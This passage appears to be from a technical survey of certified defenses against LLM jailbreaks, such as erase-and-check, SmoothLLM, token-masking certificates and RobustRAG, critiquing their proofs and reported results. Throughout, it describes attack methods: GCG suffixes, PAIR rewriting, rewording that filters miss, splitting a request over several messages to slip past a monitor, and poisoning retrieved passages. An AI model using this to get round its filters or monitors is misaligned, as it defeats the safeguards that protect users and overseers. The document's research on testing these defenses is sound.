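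The test prompts were also very short, averaging about 14 tokens, so raising the maximum length of a covered block from 10 to 30 tokens added little time. A 14-token prompt contains 95 blocks of up to 10 tokens and only 105 blocks of any length. For the same reason, the results are weak evidence about false alarms on long prompts. Covering six scattered tokens takes 6,476 copies for a 14-token prompt and about 700 times as many for a 40-token prompt.

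The safe prompts were also easy to classify. ChatGPT wrote them on subjects such as Marie Curie, Halloween traditions, and supply and demand, while all the harmful prompts came from AdvBench. A trained filter could do well on this test partly by learning how the two sources differ in style and subject.

In the first version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues said that any part of a safe prompt is also safe, and described this as a fundamental property of safe prompts. That holds for a question about Marie Curie, but not for every prompt. Erasing "not" from "Explain how not to offend a guest" reverses its meaning. Erasing words is most likely to cause a false alarm when a prompt mentions something harmful in order to prevent or report it. The 100 harmless requests in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which cover the same subjects as its 100 harmful ones, would make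 a harder test.

### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate covers only harmful requests that the filter recognizes without a suffix. Erase-and-check guarantees nothing for the 8% of AdvBench requests that Llama 2 missed, and an attacker could try sending those with no suffix. AdvBench requests are short and state their purpose openly, so a filter that flags 92% of them may do much worse on longer or less direct requests. The certified accuracy would fall by the same amount.

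Rewording is also outside the threat model, which lets the attacker add tokens but not change the request. Suppose the filter recognizes "Tell me the secret recipe", and the attacker instead asks "Which ingredients does the cook keep quiet about?" Erasing words from the new question never produces the old one, so the defense catches the new one only if the filter also recognizes its wording. Kumar and colleagues do not certify against changes to the request and leave that to future research. The audit by Pratap and colleagues tests erase-and-check on fluent jailbreaks of this kind.

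The limit on length is also less natural than a limit on the size of changes to an image. An attacker who alters a photograph often wants the change to go unnoticed, but Kumar and colleagues point out that someone attacking a language model has no need to hide the added text. If the defense covers 20 tokens, the attacker can add 21. The defender can raise d with little extra computation against suffixes, at the risk of more false alarms, but the computation soon becomes infeasible against scattered tokens.

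Chao and colleagues included erase-and-check in their public benchmark with an erase length of 20 and a different filter, Llama Guard. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives results for attacks made against four unprotected language models and then replayed with the defense in place. GCG's highest success rate on any model was 80% without the defense and 17% with it. The strongest attack, which combines a written prompt with a suffix found by random search, succeeded 78% to 93% of the time without the defense and 8% to 25% with it.

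GCG adds the kind of suffix that the certificate covers. Its remaining successes don't contradict the proof, because they presumably involve suffixes of more than 20 tokens or requests that Llama Guard would have missed even without a suffix. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, fell from as much as 71% to at most 2%. The certificate doesn't cover rewriting, so this result depends entirely on how well the filter recognized the rewritten requests. Chao and colleagues warn that replayed attacks give only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve if they targeted the defense directly.

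### Why the faster versions lose the guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also proposed three quicker versions that check only some of the copies. They tested these on suffixes of up to 20 tokens, generated with GCG to fool the DistilBERT filter. The attack was not adaptive because it targeted only the filter, not the quicker procedures around it.

RandEC checks the whole prompt and a random selection of the shortened copies. With 30% of the copies, it detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts in less than 0.03 seconds each. But the proof only applies if the filter checks the copy without the attacker's tokens, and RandEC may not draw that copy. Suppose that d is 20 and a 20-token suffix fools the filter on every copy that still contains part of it. RandEC then catches the attack only 30% of the time, and an attacker who can try three times has about a 97% chance of getting through at least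 once. The measured rate was much higher than 30%, probably because GCG's suffixes often stop working once a few of their tokens are gone, but an attacker could look for suffixes that keep working.

At each step, GreedyEC tries removing each remaining token and erases the one whose removal raises the filter's "harmful" score the most. After nine steps it detected over 94% of the attacked prompts, in less than 0.06 seconds each, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts. It works the same way wherever the attacker puts the tokens. However, nine steps can't remove a suffix of 20 tokens, so the filter never checks the original request on its own. More steps wouldn't restore the guarantee, because an attacker could choose tokens that lead the search to erase parts of the request.

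GradEC uses gradients to choose which tokens to erase. It gives every token a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to push the filter toward classifying the prompt as harmful. After each adjustment, it rounds the weights, erases the tokens that round to 0, and runs the filter on the rest. After 100 steps it detected 76% of the attacked prompts, in less than 0.4 seconds each. A gradient search can miss an erasure that would expose a harmful prompt, just as gradient attacks on purifiers missed adversarial examples. Because the defender relies on the gradient in GradEC, an attacker can try to make it misleading.

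## What does voting over perturbed prompts guarantee?

Randomized smoothing protects an image because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap, so a small change can shift only a limited share of the votes. Gaussian noise doesn't work on words, but a program can replace, hide or delete words at random, run a model on each altered copy, and count the answers as votes. If the original and attacked texts often produce the same altered copy, the attack can likewise shift only a limited share of the votes.

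Researchers first proved certificates of this kind for text classifiers, which sort news stories by topic or film reviews into positive and negative. Later jailbreak defenses use the same kind of vote, but their guarantees are much weaker.

### Replacing words with synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) considers an attacker who may replace any of the words in a text with synonyms from a table the defender also has. The defense makes many copies of the text, replacing each word in each copy with one drawn at random from a list of up to 100 related words. It then classifies the copies and returns the most common label.

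Suppose an attacker changes "film" to "movie". If both words have the same list, the change makes no difference, because the defender draws from that list either way. If the two lists share 99 of their 100 words, the draws can be paired so that both texts get the same word 99% of the time. After ten such changes, the two full copies still match with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. The attack can therefore take at most 9.6 percentage points from the leading label and give at most 9.6 to the runner-up, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than about 19 points.

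A synonym attack cut the accuracy of BERT, an early Google language model, from 91% to 20.1% on IMDB film reviews. With smoothing, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews even if the attacker could replace every word with a synonym. Longer lists of replacement words overlap more but distort the text more. With a smaller network, certified accuracy was 65.58% with lists of 20 words, 81.16% with 100, and 65.13% with 1,000.

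The proof covers only synonyms in the table. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that real attackers can find their own synonyms or misspell words.

### Hiding words instead

RanMASK hides a random selection of words and needs no synonym table. The attacker may substitute anything for the words they change.

Suppose that a text has N tokens, the defender keeps k of them at random and hides the rest, and the attacker has altered R. If a copy keeps none of the altered tokens, it is identical to the copy that the same selection would produce from the original text. The probability of this is

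P₀ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the worst case, the attacker controls the label of every other copy. The leading label A can then lose a share of at most 1 − P₀, and the runner-up B can gain at most the same share. A is certain to stay ahead if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − P₀)

Like the Gaussian theorem, this holds for any base classifier. But a lead can't exceed 100 points, so no certificate is possible unless P₀ is above one half. For a text of 100 tokens, 20 of which the attacker may alter, the requirement is severe:

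| Tokens kept | Copies with no altered token | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40 points |
| 2 | 63.8% | 72 points |
| 3 | 50.8% | 98 points |
| 4 | 40.3% | 119 points (impossible) |

The classifier would have to decide from at most three tokens, and its votes would have to be almost unanimous if it used all three. If the defender keeps half of the text or more, the guarantee fails for even one altered token, because P₀ is then at most one half.

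Some texts can be classified with most of their words hidden. On AG News, a collection of short news items, RanMASK identified the topic 91.1% of the time with 90% of the words hidden. Sentiment is harder to identify because it may depend on a single word such as "love". On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, accuracy was 92.4% with 30% of the words hidden and 83.3% with 70% hidden. Zeng and colleagues couldn't train a working classifier with 90% hidden.

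### Are RanMASK's certificates sound?

In RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues count only A's votes from copies without altered words, instead of using the worst-case bound above. They certify the text if those votes alone make a majority, which would be valid if they knew which words the attacker would alter. They estimate the number of those votes by assuming that A gets the same share of votes in copies with and without the altered words, so the condition becomes p_A × P₀ > 1/2.

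That is reasonable if the altered words are chosen at random, but an attacker can choose the words that matter most. For example, suppose each copy keeps one word of a 20-word text, and sixteen of the words lead the classifier to A while four lead it to B. If the attacker may alter seven words, P₀ is 65%, and RanMASK's condition gives 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52, which is enough for a certificate. But an attacker who alters seven of the words that favor A can leave A with nine votes and B with eleven.

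The published radii also appear to be one word too large. For SST2 with 20% of the words hidden, Zeng and colleagues list a median certified radius of one word. P₀ is then only about 20%, so their condition can't hold. Their printed algorithm keeps raising the radius until the check fails, then returns the radius that failed. If the published radii are too large by one, the median for their main AG News result would be four words instead of five.

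Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) ran RanMASK on AG News themselves for *CERT-ED* and got a median radius of two words at 93.91% accuracy. Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of three words at nearly the same accuracy.

### One extra word

Huang and colleagues point out the more basic problem that inserting a single word voids any certificate that covers only substitutions. These certificates compare two texts position by position, and an insertion near the beginning moves every later word.

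Their own method deletes each word independently with a fixed probability p, closes the gaps, and takes a vote. If an attacker makes r insertions, deletions or substitutions, the label is safe when its lead is above 2(1 − pʳ). Here pʳ takes the place of P₀. With 90% deletion, even a unanimous vote can certify at most six edits, because pʳ must be above 50%, and 0.9⁶ is 53% while 0.9⁷ is 48%.

On a set of e-mails and a set of news articles, the median certified radius reached this maximum of six, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Results were again worse on film reviews, where accuracy fell from 93.47% to 88.26% and the median radius was two edits. Huang and colleagues allowed each certificate a 5% chance of error, compared with the 0.1% usual for images.

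### Asking the model to fill in the gaps

Large language models handle text with missing words poorly unless trained for it. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) notes that simply masking their input can therefore give small certified radii. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) ask the model to fill in the masked words before it classifies the text. When more than 60% of the words are masked, they delete the masks instead, because the model's guesses could change the meaning.

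As with the denoisers for images, the added step counts as part of the base classifier, so the masking proof still applies. With the language model Alpaca, certified accuracy against changes to 5% of the words was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. Ji and colleagues take their certification procedure from an earlier version of the RanMASK paper, so its problems may affect these figures too. *CluCERT* (2025) continues this work by replacing the masked words with words of similar meaning.

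Ji and colleagues also tested the method on jailbreaks, but there they report only refusal rates and give no certificate. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting a request, the defense raised the Vicuna model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 28% to as much as 68%, with PAIR targeting the defended model.

A certificate against jailbreaks would be hard to get by deleting tokens at random. To cover a suffix of 20 added tokens, the formulas of Huang and colleagues require the probability of deleting all 20 to be above one half, which means deleting each token with a probability above 96.6%. The harmful requests that Kumar and colleagues used to test erase-and-check averaged about 16 tokens. At that deletion rate, only about half a token of such a request would remain on average, too little for any model to recognize it.

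### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) changes far fewer characters and relies instead on the observation that the suffixes GCG finds are fragile. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM works in four steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each one at random. The defender doesn't need to know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one.
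2. Get the language model's answer to every copy.
3. Use a separate test to judge whether each answer is a successful jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote, and return one of the answers that agree with it.

Without a defense, GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and about half the time against Llama 2. With more than six copies of the prompt and enough characters randomly replaced, both rates fell below 1%. Just two copies with 10% of the characters replaced cut these rates to 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama 2. PAIR's success rate fell only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4, because a fluent request can keep its meaning despite a few changed characters.

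Running ten copies of a prompt takes ten times the computation of an ordinary answer, far less than the thousands of runs that image certificates need. The GCG attack uses about 256,000 queries to find one suffix. Changing characters also makes ordinary prompts harder to answer. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, SmoothLLM with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%.

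Robey and colleagues propose a variant that avoids this loss by answering the unaltered prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. As they describe it, the variant looks unsafe, because if the random changes disable an attack in most copies, the vote finds no jailbreak and the model answers the original prompt with the attack intact. They nevertheless report similar robustness, which is hard to reconcile with their description.

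The SmoothLLM paper also reports an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM doesn't provide, so the attack optimized suffixes against a differentiable substitute and then tried them on the real defense. They worked no better than suffixes made for an undefended model. This may mean that the defense is strong, or that the substitute approximated it poorly. Several purification defenses looked equally strong until someone found a better approximation.

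### A premise about the attack

The certificate for SmoothLLM assumes that a suffix is "k-unstable". A working suffix S is k-unstable if replacing it with another string of the same length makes the jailbreak fail exactly when the two differ in at least k character positions.

Given this assumption, the guarantee follows from two counting formulas. The first gives the chance that the random changes alter at least k characters of a copy's suffix, which by assumption makes that copy safe. The second gives the chance that safe copies win the vote, which Robey and colleagues call the defense success probability.

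Apart from a misprint in the formula, the arithmetic is correct, but the assumption is very strong. It covers every other string of the same length, including other working suffixes. If an attacker runs GCG twice on the same request and finds two suffixes of equal length that differ in at least k places, neither is k-unstable. The assumption is also impossible to check directly, because an alphabet of 100 characters gives 10¹⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 95 characters, the average length of those that Robey and colleagues found for Llama 2.

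A defender can't establish k in advance, because it describes a prompt that the attacker hasn't sent yet. SmoothLLM's formula assumes that one particular attack is fragile. An attacker can look for a suffix that keeps working after many changes, which the certificate doesn't cover. Image smoothing makes no such assumption, because its radius comes from votes that the defender counts on the input at hand.

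### What if the attack only usually fails?

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. As they changed more characters, the attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate didn't drop to zero at any particular k. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, it followed approximately

success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

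At this rate, about 1.3% of attempts would still succeed no matter how many characters changed. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and generally levelled off at a higher value.

A weaker assumption therefore replaces k-instability. If the defense changes at least k characters of a suffix, the jailbreak may still succeed, but with probability at most ε. With ε = 0.05, the fitted curve gives k = 6. The worked example uses a 240-character prompt whose last 100 characters are the suffix. The defense changes 24 characters in each copy, and the organization using it wants at least a 95% chance of stopping the attack.

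On average, ten of the 24 changes fall in the suffix. The chance that at least six do is about 97.8%. Multiplying this by 0.95 gives a chance of at least 92.9% that a single copy defeats the attack, even if fewer than six changes never help. The defense fails only if more than half of the copies are jailbroken, so the chances of success are:

| Copies | Chance of stopping the attack, if the assumption holds |
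|---|---|
| 1 | at least 92.9% |
| 2 | at least 99.5% |
| 10 | at least 99.998% |

Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, but by their own formula two are enough.

The figure for ten copies is more precise than the evidence supports. The assumption is about a single suffix, but the fitted curve averages over attacks on many different requests. Suppose 95% of suffixes always fail after six changes and 5% always survive them. The average success rate is still 5%, as in the example, but voting can't stop the suffixes that always survive, so the defense would stop about 95% of attacks however many copies it used. The 99.998% figure holds only if every suffix has at most a 5% chance of surviving.

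An attacker would also prefer suffixes that survive perturbation. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who can't see the random numbers or adjust the suffix in response to the altered copies during a call to the defense. The attacker can still search for a robust suffix beforehand, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured ε on standard GCG and PAIR attacks, and they acknowledge that it needs to be measured again for other models and attacks. Their weaker assumption fits the tested attacks better than k-instability does, but it still describes only known attacks.

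### Disrupt, rectify and vote

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step to SmoothLLM. The defense randomly alters characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then spell-checks, paraphrases, translates or summarizes the copy so that the language model receives normal text. The repair operations come from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), whose defense votes over copies rewritten in these ways without first altering them at random.

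The guarantee concerns the vote. Let α be the chance that the model refuses one altered copy of an attacked prompt. With n copies, the defense succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2n) )

For ten copies and a 5% chance of failure, the bound requires α to be at least 0.887. The bound is a correct, standard result about repeated independent trials. Lin and colleagues call it tight, but an exact calculation shows that an α of about 0.70 is enough. For fewer than six copies, the formula requires an α above 1, so it can't support the faster two-copy version that they also tested.

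The theorem doesn't show that α reaches 0.887, or even 0.70, for a new attack. If an attacker finds a prompt whose altered copies the model refuses only 30% of the time, voting makes the defense worse, because it would stop that prompt about 15% of the time with ten copies, compared with 30% with one.

Lin and colleagues try to fill this gap by assuming that α grows at least in proportion to the amount of disruption, at a rate L they call a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change, so it can't ensure that α grows at all. Their conclusion that enough disruption guarantees success therefore depends on an unproven minimum rate of growth.

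The test results are better than SmoothLLM's. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna for the version that learns which repair to use, and the share of ordinary instructions the model followed. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack combines several jailbreak strategies.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | PAIR aimed at the defense | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | – | 38.1% |
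| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 12% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing preserved almost all of the model's usefulness. Erase-and-check stopped slightly more attacks but halved the share of instructions the model followed. Answering took 7.7 seconds with ten copies of the prompt and 0.7 seconds with one.

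Only PAIR attacked the complete defense. Lin and colleagues left out an adaptive version of GCG because the defense has no gradient, so the 0% for GCG applies only to suffixes made for an undefended model.

### A certificate with the wrong condition

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the stricter approach of hiding tokens. Its method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, hides a random selection of the user's tokens but always keeps the system's own instructions and formatting. A vote over the model's outputs then determines whether to refuse. Cheng and colleagues also train the model to recognize harmful requests from incomplete text.

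With 70% of the tokens kept, GCG's success rate against Llama 3 reportedly fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. The reported average certified radius was 14.6 tokens, which, if correct, would provide a worst-case guarantee of the kind SmoothLLM lacks.

Their theorem says that the label is safe when

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P₀

But their proof, which follows the earlier argument for masking, ends with the condition p_A − p_B > 2(1 − P₀). They state that this gives the theorem, but it doesn't, because the theorem's condition requires a lead 100 points smaller.

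A three-token prompt shows that the theorem is false. Suppose each copy keeps one token, and two tokens lead the model to refuse while the third leads it to comply. Refusal wins two votes to one, a lead of 1/3. If the attacker may alter one token, P₀ is 2/3. The theorem then requires a lead above −1/3, so it certifies the refusal. But the attacker can alter one of the two tokens that favored refusal so that compliance wins two votes to one. The condition from the proof requires a lead above 2/3, so it correctly does not certify the refusal.

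The difference removes most of the reported protection. The next table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radii their proof allows, even when the vote is unanimous. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
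| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

At the recommended setting of 70%, the proof can't guarantee protection against a change to even one token. The settings that could guarantee it against several changes make the model much worse at answering questions.

The mistaken condition doesn't explain all of the reported radii either. With 70% of the tokens kept, P₀ is at most 0.3 to the power R. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the printed theorem would allow a radius of at most seven at the stated error limit of 0.001, but the reported median is eight and the average is 14.6. The text also conflicts with the results table. It gives SmoothLLM's certified accuracy for one altered token as 37.8%, but the table lists that figure for three.

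The low attack success rates may still be real, since they don't depend on the theorem. They are empirical evidence, like the results for SmoothLLM and Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing.

Even with the condition corrected, the proof would not cover the most familiar jailbreaks. Cheng and colleagues say that their attacker may substitute, insert or delete tokens, but their proof compares two prompts of the same length, position by position. GCG lengthens the prompt by appending tokens, so the proof doesn't cover even a one-token suffix.

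## Are the language-model guarantees comparable to those for images?

Some language-model guarantees are comparable to those for images. With the correct condition, a masking certificate is the same kind of guarantee as an image certificate, because the defender measures everything required for the proof on the prompt itself. Erase-and-check also has a valid theorem, but it covers only requests that the filter recognizes. SmoothLLM has a different kind of guarantee, because it depends on how an unknown attack behaves.

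| | Image smoothing | Erase-and-check | SmoothLLM | Token masking or deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Any change with an l2 size below the radius | Up to d tokens added to a request | A suffix that fails once k of its characters change | Up to R replaced tokens; deletion also covers insertions |
| Assumption | Fresh noise; nothing about how the network works | The filter flags the request without the added tokens | The attack is fragile | Fresh random choices; nothing about how the model works |
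| Can the defender check it? | Yes, by counting votes on the input | Only on test requests | Not for a new attack | Yes, by counting votes on the input |
| What is certified | A label | The filter's verdict "harmful" | The chance that the vote stops the jailbreak | A label, such as "refuse" |
| Model calls | 100 to predict; usually 10,000 to 100,000 to certify | 21 filter calls for a 20-token suffix; about 4.6 million for six scattered tokens in a 40-token prompt | About 10 | About 15 to certify one token; about 220 for six |

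The call counts in the last column assume that the defender keeps 10% of the tokens, every copy gets the same answer, and the error limit is 0.001. The counts are low because this setting certifies at most six tokens, with a large loss of accuracy.

When erase-and-check passes a prompt, the defender can't tell whether the request is harmless or is a harmful one that the filter would miss even without an attack. Image certificates have a similar weakness, since a certified label can be wrong. But smoothing gives a radius for each image, while erase-and-check gives only the share of known harmful requests that the filter catches.

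A defender using SmoothLLM can measure how fragile known attacks are, but the result also depends on how the defense alters the text. When Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced a block of consecutive characters, GCG's fitted success rate on Llama 2 levelled off at 4.3%, compared with 1.3% when they replaced scattered characters.

### Why text is harder to certify

People can reword a request completely without changing what it asks for, and counting changed words then puts the new wording no closer to the original than an unrelated sentence. For example, "Tell me the secret recipe" and "What goes into this dish?" each have five words and share none. A certificate for the first would have to cover five substitutions to include the second. It would then also cover "Remember to water my plants", so the defense would have to refuse that too.

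Images have a milder version of this problem, since a small camera movement changes almost every pixel. But an l2 limit still describes one real kind of attack, changes too faint to notice. A jailbreak doesn't need to go unnoticed, so the attacker can add a long story, invent characters or reword the whole request.

A certificate also guarantees less for a language model than for an image classifier, because it covers only a decision about the model's answer, such as whether to refuse, whereas an image classifier's label is its entire output. In the defense by Lin and colleagues, if the model accepts most of the altered copies, the user receives its answer to the original question, and the vote doesn't check the content of that answer. The program that judges whether a response is harmful can also be wrong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn that such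 judges are themselves models that an attacker can fool.

Tests are also less reliable for text. On images, gradient attacks take little compute and find adversarial examples better than people can. On language models, Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks as slow, compute-intensive and often worse than a skilled person working by trial and error. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier. This makes proofs more valuable for language models, although they are also harder to get.

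### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues reported tests of jailbreaks that contain no removable string. They collected prompts mainly from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and tried 100 of them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts used role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. They averaged about 400 tokens, much longer than the requests in the original tests of erase-and-check.

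SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt, with 10% of the characters changed in each copy. Erase-and-check removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens from the end of the prompt. The table shows how many of the 100 jailbreaks succeeded on each model.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 |
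| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean success rate | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% |

On average, neither defense helped. Erase-and-check averaged 13.16% at all three erasure depths, so erasing half of the prompt worked no better than erasing a tenth. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this before looking at the data, because the harmful meaning is spread across the whole prompt and erasing part of it never reveals a plain request.

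These results don't refute either theorem, because the prompts didn't meet the premises of either one. If the filter misses a role-play prompt as written, erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't cover that prompt. SmoothLLM's theorem assumes a fragile suffix, but a 400-token story stays intelligible when some of its letters change.

The averages also hide a problem with the measurements. Phi-4 and Granite were the only models that complied with any of the prompts without a defense, and on those two, erase-and-check reduced successful attacks from 80 to 63 out of 200. The mean barely moved because 16 new successes appeared on three models that had refused every prompt, which should not happen with a filter that can only block prompts. The models may have answered differently on different runs, or the auditors' implementation of the defense may be responsible.

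Pratap and colleagues' counts also suggest that their implementation of erase-and-check differs from the original. They report 283 test records in which every shortened version of the prompt was unsafe, and count 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defense missed. Under the original rule, the defense blocks a prompt if the filter gives even one "harmful" verdict, so it should have blocked all 91 if "unsafe" refers to the filter's verdict. The audit is therefore better evidence that the certificate doesn't cover such prompts than of how well erase-and-check handles them.

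The rise on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% was the largest change for the worse in the single-message tests. The auditors suggest that random typing errors can weaken a model's refusals when it is already close to complying. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The p-value is about 0.03, with no correction for multiple comparisons, and this was one of 30 comparisons between a defended and an undefended model. The table also has unexplained changes of up to 11 points elsewhere, which make a 14-point change less surprising.

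The attackers didn't know which defense they faced, and nobody adapted the prompts to it. Failures still count against a defense, since a tailored attack should do at least as well, but the zeros in the table are weak evidence about how a defense would fare against a determined attacker. Four of the six models refused every prompt even without a defense, so the audit could show an improvement on only the other two.

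The models that looked safe did much worse when the attacker split a request over four messages. The attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from zero to 75.7%, and OLMo, the most resistant model, complied in 5% of conversations. These tests used a monitor that adds up evidence of harm after each message and stops the conversation when the total is high enough. This rule provably detects the start of an attack about as quickly as possible, provided that messages look more suspicious on average once the attack begins. In these tests each message looked harmless, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of the successful attacks. SmoothLLM and erase-and-check certify single prompts, so their theorems don't cover an attack spread over several messages either.

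### What have adaptive attacks shown?

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published language-model defenses, much as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had attacked image defenses in 2018. They chose an attack suited to each defense and gave it plenty of computation. The attacks came from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a public contest with more than 500 participants. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

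The defenses fall into four groups:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add instructions or markers to the prompt.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that look for malicious text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know, such as a hidden test question.

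PIGuard was the most robust of the filters, but the automated search still succeeded against it 71% of the time. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when it used no information about the defense and 95% when it used the defense's design. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues describe none of the 12 defenses as certified, and the list includes neither SmoothLLM nor erase-and-check. Like the 2018 study, their study is strong evidence about defenses supported only by tests, but it provides no evidence about whether certificates can fail when their assumptions hold. It still matters for erase-and-check because that defense depends on a filter. The filters in the study mostly screened for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, while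 erase-and-check needs a filter that detects harmful requests. But both kinds of filter are trained models, and a certificate for added tokens doesn't stop an attacker from searching for wording that the filter misses.

Several teams have attacked SmoothLLM. The adaptive suffixes that Robey and colleagues tried worked no better than non-adaptive ones, but Lin and colleagues ran the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR directly against four models defended by SmoothLLM. The table shows PAIR's success rates.

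| Model | No defense | Aimed at SmoothLLM | Aimed at erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 60% | 12% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32% | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 40% | 10% |

SmoothLLM gave only modest protection against rewriting. These figures come from a paper proposing a competing defense, but the attack was a standard one that used feedback from the defended model, so a specially designed attack might do better. Erase-and-check did much better here than in the audit, probably because its filter could still recognize most of the rewritten requests.

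The worst published result for SmoothLLM comes from an older paper, *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024). It reported attack success rates above 80%, and mostly above 95%, on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models protected by SmoothLLM, by a filter for improbable text, or by both. The attack doesn't depend on a fragile suffix, so this result also doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows how little of the threat the theorem covers.

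### Certified retrieval

The limits are more natural when a language model reads documents that other people wrote. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. An attacker who gets one page into the search results can fill it with false claims or instructions to the model. It therefore makes sense to assume that the attacker controls a limited number of passages and can write anything in them.

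In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build RobustRAG, a certified defense. Xiang had earlier worked on PatchCleanser, a defense for images against attackers who can likewise put anything inside one limited area. RobustRAG has the model answer the question separately from each passage, so a malicious passage can corrupt only its own answer. It then combines the answers.

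For multiple-choice questions, the system combines the answers by a plain vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and the attacker controls one. If the votes from the nine honest passages are six for Everest and three for K2, the attacker can raise K2 only to four. In general, the result is safe if the leader's margin among the honest passages is larger than the number of malicious passages. The vote needs no random noise, and the guarantee has no probability of error.

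Open-ended questions are harder because two correct answers may use different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any passage.

Suppose a keyword must appear in at least two answers to survive. The nine answers from clean passages mention "Everest" six times, "Nepal" once and "Fuji" never. One malicious passage can't remove "Everest" or add enough mentions for "Fuji" to survive, so it can only affect whether "Nepal" does. The certification program runs the model on both possible keyword lists and records the worse answer. It can cover every passage an attacker might write because they all lead to a limited number of final answers. If there are more borderline words, the program tries every combination, but it gives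 up if there are more than 15.

Another version combines the answers while the model is writing them. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model gives that token after reading each passage. A probability can't exceed 1, so one malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token is far enough ahead, the attacker can't change which token leads.

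With one malicious passage out of ten, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on open-ended questions with short answers. Each set had only 100 questions, so the figures are uncertain by up to about ten points. For short biographies, Xiang and colleagues sometimes checked only a random sample of the possible answers, which gives an estimate rather than a proof.

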